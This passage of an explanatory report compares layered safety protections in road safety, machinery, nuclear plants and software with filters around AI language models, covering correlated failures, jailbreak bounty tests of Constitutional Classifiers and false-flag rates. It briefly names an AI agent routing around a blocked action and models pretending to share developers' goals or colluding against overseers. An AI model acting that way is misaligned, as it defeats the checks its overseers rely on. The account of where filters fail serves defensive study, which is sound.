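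"The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities" (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless. But the benefit was significantly smaller than the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had estimated. One possible reason is that people who start wearing belts only when a law forces them to differ from those who already did. The result is good evidence that drivers don't cancel out the whole benefit of belts by driving less carefully, although it doesn't rule out a small effect of this kind.

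Compensation seems stronger for some other features. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cars with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as cars without them, and observers found that drivers with the new brakes took more risks in some respects. This fits the American experience, where antilock brakes have not measurably reduced deaths. In his review *Risky Business* (2000), James Hedlund argues that people are more likely to compensate when they notice a safety measure, when it affects how they do a task, when they have a reason to change and when they are free to do so. A driver can feel better brakes on an ordinary journey and use them to go faster, but a stronger door is much harder to notice or exploit.

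### Defeated machine guards

Workers sometimes disable protective devices. In 2006 the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published a survey of how often people bypass machine guards. Safety specialists estimated that about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines were disabled permanently or some of the time, and that this contributed to about a quarter of accidents on those machines. The exact figures are uncertain because they are estimates from people who knew the workplaces, not counts from surprise inspections.

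Workers gave mostly practical reasons, such as wanting to finish faster, see the work better or avoid awkward movements. Setting up a machine or clearing a fault was especially difficult because they often needed to open a guard while some part was still moving. A guard designed only for normal production gave them no safe way to do this.

Bypassing at such rates can make a guard much less effective. Suppose a guard prevents 95% of injuries when it is in place, but workers bypass it 37% of the time. If the danger is the same throughout, the guard prevents only 0.63 × 0.95, or about 60%, of injuries. It will prevent fewer if people tend to bypass it during the most dangerous jobs. Improving the guard from 95% to 99% would raise the overall figure by less than three percentage points. Halving the time workers bypass it, perhaps by adding a slow mode for setting up, would raise it by about 18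 percentage points.

Operators of the Therac-25 had a similar problem with interruptions. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose warnings on some days, and operators could resume treatment by pressing a single key. AECL's final changes required them to re-enter all the treatment settings after any dose-related interruption. This made it harder to continue without thinking, but it could also have given busy staff another reason to look for a workaround.

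### What carries over to AI

The Therac-25 is the closest of these cases to an AI agent, because unreliable software controlled something dangerous. A payment limit outside the model, like the one in the refund example, can do the job of the missing interlock, provided that the agent cannot change the limit or pay by another route. Developers should be cautious about removing the limit just because an agent has behaved well, since the limit may be why its errors have done no harm, as with the Therac-20. A log of blocked actions would help them check whether this is the case.

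The German survey suggests that developers should also measure how often users turn a guardrail off and find out why, because testing it while it is switched on shows only part of how well it works in practice. A programmer who disables approval requests may, like the metalworker who opens a guard, want to get on with the job. People who trust a filter may also check an AI system's answers less carefully, much as some taxi drivers took more risks with better brakes. Developers have to measure this effect for each product, because the amount of compensation varied widely across the road studies.

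The numbers from other industries do not carry over to AI. Engineers can design a barrier around physical laws and the limits of the human body, which change little from year to year. The National Academies' *Study Charge and Origin* describes how engineers test roadside devices by crashing a vehicle into them and assessing the result against set criteria. An AI developer has no comparable force to measure in text, and no threshold like the 30 km/h limit for pedestrians separates a novelist's question about poisons from a murderer's.

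NHTSA could compare cars built before and after a change because the cars and roads otherwise changed slowly. A developer may replace an AI model several times a year, so a filter that worked well on one version may not work as well on the next. However, developers can run experiments that road authorities could not. A road authority could not install barriers for a random half of the cars on the same road, but a developer can test a new filter on a random share of requests, or have it record what it would have blocked without blocking anything, and collect thousands of results within a day.

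Those results are useful only if someone learns about the harm. Police and hospitals notice most road deaths, and American authorities have recorded them in a national database since 1975. AI has no comparable count, which makes it closer to the medical devices of the 1980s. Leveson and Turner cite a government study which found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Hospitals using the Therac-25 did not have to report accidents to its manufacturer, AECL, which told at least two of them that it knew of no similar cases. Each hospital had to investigate with little or no information from the others.

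The most serious difference between these industries and AI is that an attacker wants to cause harm and adapts to an AI filter, whereas drivers still want to avoid a crash, even though they may drive a little faster when they feel safer. An AI agent can also get past a limit without anyone wishing harm, if it treats a blocked action as an obstacle and finds another route to its goal. A developer therefore can't use the 90% reduction from automatic train brakes to predict how well an AI filter will work. Tests against people and agents actively trying to get past the filter would give a better estimate, and the developer would have to repeat them as new methods appeared.

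## How layers of protection combine, and how they fail together

Few dangerous systems depend on a single protection. A railway, for example, has trained drivers, signals and automatic brakes. Layering protections in this way, known as defence in depth, can work very well even if each one is mediocre, as long as they fail for unrelated reasons. If one cause can defeat them all, the extra layers may add almost nothing.

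### Five levels in a nuclear power station

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, describes five levels of defence.

| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Wide safety margins and good construction |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Automatic systems that correct the pressure before it reaches a limit |
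| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems that protect the reactor core after a pipe breaks |
| 4 | Limit accidents worse than those | Cooling the reactor with any fresh water available |
| 5 | Limit the harm if radioactive material escapes | Evacuation and controls on food |

Each level takes over when the one before it fails. The levels follow an accident as it gets worse, unlike ISO's order for machinery, which ranks measures by how dependable they are. Prevention still comes first, because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left its normal operating conditions.

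The IAEA expects all levels of protection to be available when a nuclear plant is producing power, so having several does not entitle an operator to run the plant without one. It also rejects the idea that good plans for managing a severe accident can excuse a poor design.

The levels need to be independent, so that whatever defeats one doesn't also defeat the next. A fire, for instance, could both cause an accident and disable the equipment meant to control it, so designers put duplicate safety systems in separate fire zones.

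At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* reproduces the IAEA's later advice that no single hazard should challenge all the layers of protection at once. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) raises a similar concern about small modular reactors. Several reactors on one site may share a control room or a spent fuel pool, so one fault could affect them all.

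### Holes that line up

James Reason, the psychologist who classified unsafe acts, also created the Swiss cheese model, the best-known picture of defence in depth. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that keep moving and changing size. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up.

James Reason distinguished active failures, such as a nurse giving a patient the wrong drug, from latent failures, which can go unnoticed for months. A hospital that keeps two drugs in similar packaging on the same shelf has a latent failure. Investigators who look for latent failures are less likely to stop at the last person who made a mistake.

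One event can make holes in several slices, so the picture is misleading if it suggests that holes line up only by chance. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recounts how an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, so only a simple low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

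Ee and colleagues see this as a warning against relying on just a few layers. It is also a warning against counting layers without asking what could defeat them, because in a plane crash that bomb had far less protection than you would expect from four layers.

### Multiplying the failure rates

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries often quantify their protections using a method called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often an event that could cause an accident occurs, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each layer fails.

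Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises too high ten times a year. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, the automatic shut-off fails one time in ten, and the relief valve fails one time in 100.

**10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year**

Three fairly ordinary layers have reduced ten accidents a year to one in 1,000 years.

Layers can also make safety easier to demonstrate. By the 3/*n* rule, about 30 trials without a failure are enough to show that a layer fails less than once in 10 trials, and about 300 to show that it fails less than once in 100. An engineer could test the three layers separately in about 360 trials, while showing directly that the whole system fails less than once in 10,000 triggers would take about 30,000 trials. The IAEA points out that when a plant has several independent levels, each needs only moderate reliability, and operating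 experience can provide the failure rates.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure does not make another's more likely. Testing the layers one at a time gives no evidence of independence.

### When the same cases defeat both layers

Layers can fail together even if their builders worked independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why this happens in N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write a program to the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote of the results.

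Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on that input is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging this over all the inputs that the programs will receive gives:

**chance that both fail = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ***

If failures were independent, the chance that two programs both fail on an input would be the square of the average chance that one fails. The actual chance is that square plus the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs and is never negative. On average, then, separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard.

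The same reasoning applies to two safety filters that tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose each filter fails in 91% of the hardest 10% of cases and in 1% of the rest, which makes its overall failure rate 10%. If the filters failed independently across all cases, both would fail in 1% of them. But even if they fail independently within the hard cases, both fail in 83% of those (0.91 × 0.91), or 8.3% of all cases. The second filter therefore misses 83% of the cases that get past the first, compared with 10% of cases overall.

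The table applies this pattern to the chemical reactor.

| Layers that share the hard cases | Accidents a year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Alarm and shut-off | 0.0083 | 120 years |
| All three | 0.075 | 13 years |

In the last row, the relief valve fails in 9.1% of the hard cases and 0.1% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is still 1%. An engineer who tested each layer separately would measure the same three failure rates in every row, so they could not tell a system that lasts 1,000 years from one that lasts 13.

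Two layers can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the cases that are hard for each filter are easy for the other, both fail in only 0.19% of cases. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. The best filter to add is one that does well where the existing one does badly, even if its average performance is no better.

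Eckhardt and Lee had little data from real programs, so they used hypothetical patterns of how likely programs were to fail on each input. In one pattern, a program failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and no input caused more than a tenth of programs to fail. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. In their model, the vote needed 17 programs to reach that failure rate.

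Voting makes failure more likely on inputs that most programmers would get wrong. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a single program fails on it 60% of the time, and a vote among three fails 65% of the time. Adding more programs to the vote brings the failure rate closer to 100%. Protections that can each block an action on their own avoid this problem, because only one of them has to work.

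The formula also averages over inputs from ordinary use. An attacker who finds the hard tenth of cases will probably send only those, and the two filters will then fail together 83% of the time.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption on real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other.

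Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared. They then ran every program on the same million tests and compared the results with those of a version they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

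About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give the wrong answer once a computer has rounded the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain the faults either, since in their preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities.

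Having several programs still helped a great deal. Calculated from the published counts, an average program fails about 700 times in a million tests, while a vote among three programs chosen at random goes wrong about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have gone wrong only about once in a million tests. Someone who assumed independence would have been right to add the two programs, but would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 30.

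The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works.

Some systems use a second program to detect errors instead of outvoting them. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red whenever the results differed. This design is fail-safe, like a dead man's switch. If one program failed, trains might wait for no reason, but an accident would require both programs to make the same error.

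Writing a program several times is expensive, so this method stayed mostly within safety-critical industries. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But if one language model writes all the versions, they may share more faults than the students' programs did.

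### Shared weaknesses in AI systems

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether the methods developers use to make AI systems safe would fail together. It begins with an example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the protections always fail together, they all fail 10% of the time, the same rate as a single protection.

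Even a small shared weakness spoils the first result. If one case in 1,000 defeats every protection, the combined failure rate cannot fall below one in 1,000, no matter how many protections there are.

Dung and Mai consider seven methods and seven conditions that could make a method fail:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the extra cost or weaker performance that the method brings.
- AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
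- Early in training, a model starts to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- AI systems collude with each other against the people overseeing them.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- A model behaves well in situations like those in its training but dangerously elsewhere.

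| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People judge the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI model judges them, using written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter activity inside the model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
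| Scientist AI | A proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI models, then uses the results to train a stronger model | 2 |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are easy to add to today's systems, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. A developer who uses all three may therefore have little more protection against those five than a developer who uses one.

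Debate and representation engineering look like a better combination. Debate might expose a model that is pretending to share its developers' goals, which representation engineering could miss. Representation engineering is less vulnerable to most of the conditions that could defeat debate. The only danger they share is that a model will behave badly in situations unlike its training. But Dung and Mai point out that nobody has shown debate works in a leading general-purpose system.

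This analysis is theoretical and based on the two researchers' reading and judgement. It doesn't estimate how likely each condition is, and two methods that share a condition won't necessarily fail in the same cases. Some of the classifications are also doubtful. The paper's table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to pretence or collusion, but the text suggests it may be vulnerable to both, which would raise its count from two to four.

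The paper concentrates on methods that shape the model itself and leaves out monitoring and adversarial testing. Its findings therefore don't count against extrinsic controls such as payment limits, and if anything they strengthen the case for them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether different language models make the same errors, using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both gave a wrong answer, they gave the same one 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

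*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. This is a problem for any system in which one model checks another's work, including filters built on the model they guard.

These results probably do not carry over exactly to safety filters. Both papers examined models that companies have since replaced, and models can agree on a wrong answer for several reasons. For instance, an error in the answer key would make two correct models appear to make the same mistake. A developer combining two filters also needs to know how often both fail, but the 60% figure only describes cases where both models have already failed.

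### The case against adding layers

Layers of protection can help even when their failures are correlated, but several researchers have argued that adding more layers can make a system less safe.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems where parts interact in unexpected ways and there is little time to react. A safety device is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

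Knight and Leveson likewise note that extra components can reduce a system's overall reliability. Leveson later cited flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft in which all the software problems came from the part that managed the redundant systems, while the simpler flight control software worked perfectly.

Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident whenever something goes wrong.

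| Layers | Chance that all fail | Chance that a layer causes an accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.501% |

In this example, risk is lowest with three layers and rises slightly with each additional one, so the critics are right that a system can have too many. But going from one layer to three still cuts the risk by about 96%, so the example doesn't justify a developer stopping at one.

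Layers can also hide faults. When one protection catches an error, nobody may notice that the part before it has stopped working. The Therac-20's interlocks hid a fatal software bug in this way. A system that began with three working layers may be down to one without anybody knowing.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, warned that guards may be less careful when they know other guards are on duty, and that managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 5% of errors. If a second reviewer joins and each now misses 25%, independently of the other, together they miss 6.25%, more than the single reviewer did.

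Confidence in protection seems to have contributed to the Fukushima accident. World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano* quotes the IAEA's director general on a widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable". He was talking about nuclear plants in general, so this is not direct evidence that having several layers of protection made people careless.

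Leveson's more basic objection, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), is that many accidents happen even though every component does what its specification requires, because the specification itself is wrong or the components interact badly. Duplicating a component doesn't prevent these accidents. If Mars Polar Lander had carried a second computer with the same software, that computer would also have shut down the engine too early.

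This objection is convincing against copies of the same component but weaker against a layer with a different, much narrower specification, such as a relief valve. Even so, every layer's specification may omit a hazard that nobody has thought of.

The other objections also have partial answers. Regular tests can reveal a broken layer before anyone needs it, and the IAEA's rule against running a plant with a layer missing gives the operator a reason to repair it. Carelessness has to be severe to cancel all the benefit of a second reviewer. In the example above, the pair does worse than one reviewer working alone only if each misses more than 22% of errors, over four times the original rate. Such a high rate is possible when people approve dozens of requests a day, so a developer should measure how many errors reviewers miss before relying on a second one.

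Perrow's objection is the hardest to settle, because nobody can reliably count the unexpected interactions in a system before they happen. Designers can still prefer layers with few connections to the rest of the system.

### Designing layers that fail separately

Designers make layers diverse so that whatever defeats one is unlikely to defeat the next. The IAEA recommends physical separation to protect against hazards such as fire and flood, and different designs to protect against errors in design or maintenance. In an AI system, a payment limit and a text filter are more diverse than two text filters, because the limit does not depend on how a request is worded. Buying the second filter from another company may help less than expected if the models behind both filters make similar errors.

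Each layer should also be simple enough for engineers to understand how it can fail. The switch in the Goldsboro bomb had this advantage. For the same reason, some engineers pair a complicated AI controller with a simple backup that takes over near a danger limit. A simple layer usually covers fewer hazards, so it can seldom fully replace a more complicated one.

Engineers should test each layer with the others switched off, or a good first layer will stop the test cases before they reach the second. The choice of test cases also matters, because two filters improved with the same list of known attacks will both get better at stopping those attacks but may still miss the same new ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar effect, in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

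Testing each layer separately does not show how well they work together, so the developer also has to test the second filter on the attacks that get past the first. If it misses 10% of them, the same share it misses of attacks in general, it adds as much protection as it would if the two filters failed independently. If it misses 83%, the developer would probably gain more by replacing it with a different type of control than by adding a third filter of the same type.

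## Filters on what a language model receives and produces

Chatbot developers put several layers of protection around a language model. Most of these layers evaluate text, which makes them harder to build than a relief valve or a payment limit.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a student asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. An input classifier, usually a smaller language model, first scores how likely the question is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold the developer has chosen, the system refuses to answer. The student is asking for ordinary safety advice, so the question should pass.

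The main model then receives the question and may refuse to answer because of its training. It can also give a partial answer, such as naming the mixtures to avoid without giving quantities. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists this kind of training, to refuse or respond safely, among the company's protections.

An output classifier scores the answer while the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic built to update its score after every token and stop the answer once the score gets too high. Users can read the answer as it appears, so the system can't take back what is already on the screen. The filter also depends on the software around the classifier. During one test, a fault let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

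Users sometimes still get an answer when a filter blocks a request. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions: Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners who defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. The two share the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse. On tasks that trigger its classifiers, Fable 5 scores about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

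In the last check, software and staff look for patterns across an account's past conversations, because fifty related questions can reveal more than a single question can. The developer can then restrict or close the account. Anthropic's risk report lists this offline monitoring alongside real-time classifiers, access controls and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that monitoring of this kind can miss some misuse and that closing accounts can obstruct useful safety research.

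### Training a classifier from a written list

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a list of permitted and restricted content. It calls this list a constitution, the same name it uses for the separate document that describes how its models should behave. For chemical weapons, the restricted content includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted content includes school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, which covers the student's question.

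Sharma and colleagues turn the list into a classifier in five steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category, along with harmless and harmful answers.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known ways of disguising a request, so that the classifier does not depend on particular words.
3. Another model invents new attacks to add to the examples.
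4. The developers add a large collection of ordinary, harmless requests.
5. They train a language model to tell the two groups apart, then choose the threshold for blocking.

An output classifier has to score unfinished answers, although its training labels describe complete ones. Two answers may start with the same harmless paragraph before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would teach the classifier to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoid this by giving each token a training weight proportional to exp(*z*/*τ*), where *z* is its current harm score and *τ* controls how strongly high scores count, so the harmless opening has little influence. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word is less likely to stop an answer.

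A filter's list of categories is a specification, so it can be incomplete like any other. But it is much narrower than the main model's specification because it only has to define certain categories of text. People can also read the list and add to it when they find a gap.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that filters can cover only the categories and labelled examples they are given, and may miss subtle harms or harm in other languages. They are also concerned about conversations that go wrong gradually. A chatbot supporting someone in distress, for example, might drift into bad advice over many replies that each look acceptable alone.

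### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the first, but it refused far too many requests to be usable. The second refused far fewer, but it faced only automated attacks.

The first system was designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with most of the steps.

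Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, although nine reports answered more than six.

This was a hard test, but the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that refused everything would have passed. The grading also had weaknesses that many of the best reports exploited, so those reports probably contained less useful help than their scores suggest.

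In a sample of the attacks, about 16% produced a harmful answer when the model had no protection. Adding refusal training reduced this to 14%, then adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that had got past the earlier layers. Refusal training looks weak here partly because the participants had written their attacks to get past a guarded model.

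The second system covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. It blocked 95% of automated attacks of kinds it hadn't been trained on, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, which is only about 19 of the 5,000 tested, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Longer lists can make a filter considerably more intrusive. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader list from the first test, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

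### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues later found attacks that could get past classifiers of this type, and tested three replacements. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost compared with the previous generation | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
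|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Checking the request and answer together helps because an answer can seem harmless without the request, but it takes more computation. The third system reduces the computation by sending only about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. The small classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users because its flags only trigger a second check.

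The final system starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes as it processes text. A probe on one of Google's open models would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In Anthropic's system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines their scores:

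**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other. This makes the probe a better addition to the classifier than a second classifier would be, since layers add more protection when they fail on different cases.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic measured refusals by running the system on a month of real traffic and recording what it flagged.

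The lower cost is the clearest improvement. If the previous generation still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new system would add less than 1%.

The evidence for better protection is weaker, because it depends on a single discovery. If the final system had been as weak as the previous generation, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test also can't show that the final system is safer than the third one. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

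In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the previous generation to 0.05% for the final system. They emphasise a larger fall, from 0.38%, but that starting figure comes from the 2025 paper. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates than the final one.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate filter can be wrong most of the time when it flags a request. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests, of which 10,000 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It stops 9,500 harmful requests and flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct.

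This happens because harmless requests are so much more common. If *r* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then:

**share of flags that are right = *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*)**

The developer can raise the threshold so that the filter flags only the clearest cases, or add another check. The table assumes that a higher threshold reduces false flags tenfold but lowers the catch rate to 80%. In the last row, a sensitive first check flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, then passes the flagged requests to the original filter.

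| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 9,500 | 99,990 | 9% |
| Higher threshold | 8,000 | 9,999 | 44% |
| Sensitive first check, then the original filter | 9,405 | 5,000 | 65% |

The two-stage arrangement stops almost as much harm as the original filter and blocks a twentieth as many harmless requests. This assumes that the second check is as accurate on suspicious-looking requests as on ordinary ones. If the second check wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests it receives, the system blocks about 50,000 harmless requests.

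The best threshold depends on how bad each type of error is. The original filter blocks between ten and eleven harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That is acceptable if the harmful request is for help with a nerve agent and a false flag annoys the user for a minute, but not if the filter is meant to stop mildly offensive jokes. It therefore makes sense to reserve the strictest filters for a few very dangerous subjects.

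False flags also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Suppose 1% of the 100 million requests are about chemistry and all the false flags fall on them. A filter with an overall false-positive rate of 0.1% would then block one in ten harmless chemistry questions, and a chemistry teacher might reasonably find the product useless.

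A developer who closed accounts after a single flag would punish about ten innocent users for each guilty one. Having people review every flag would be fairer but expensive, since the original filter's 109,490 flags would take about 3,650 hours to review at two minutes each.

A filter's flags are more reliable where harmful requests are more common. Among accounts that already look suspicious, perhaps one request in 100 is harmful instead of one in 10,000. About 91% of the same filter's flags would then be correct. This is a good reason to use an account's history, provided the earlier flags were not mistakes, such as flags on a chemistry teacher's legitimate questions.

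### Safeguards on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layers similar to those the student's question went through: trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection of misuse.

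When OpenAI tested attempts to get past its models' refusals on cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Part of this gap may come from the choice of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that earlier models are expected to score lower because the fixed sets of attacks were designed to beat them. Half the attacks in each set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes Astra's results on those attacks more convincing.

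A 91.5% refusal rate would be weak protection by itself because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers, which it says make misuse much harder.

Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and OpenAI takes more context into account when it monitors those users. At first, only a small group of testers can use the model for advanced security work, and wider access for defenders will follow. Vetting users gives OpenAI information that a filter cannot get from the text, since an attacker and a defender may ask the same question about a security flaw.

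OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security. A separate monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. If it intervenes in a task running through another company's software, the task stops.

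OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra itself handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. This is compatible with the warning about interruptions, because a model can get better at judging requests while the checks around it become stricter. But OpenAI made these measurements itself, and users experience the combined effect of the model and its filters.

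A developer can also reduce false flags by making the model less dangerous. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the classifiers for this Anthropic model trigger 85% less often than those for Fable 5. He connects the drop with Anthropic's decisions to keep Opus 5 smaller and not to train it on cybersecurity, but doubts that this approach will work for long. The approach resembles inherently safe design, since a model with fewer dangerous abilities needs less guarding.

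### Attackers still get through

Bengio and colleagues judge filters to be very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but found that determined attackers still succeeded at a relatively high rate, though that rate had been falling. They drew on results that developers had reported for major models released up to August 2025, where an attacker had ten attempts. These results do not cover Astra or Anthropic's latest classifiers, which came later.

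Developers train models to resist newly discovered attacks, but attackers keep finding others. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Bengio and colleagues also point out that companies differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare those safeguards.

### Can a weaker filter catch everything?

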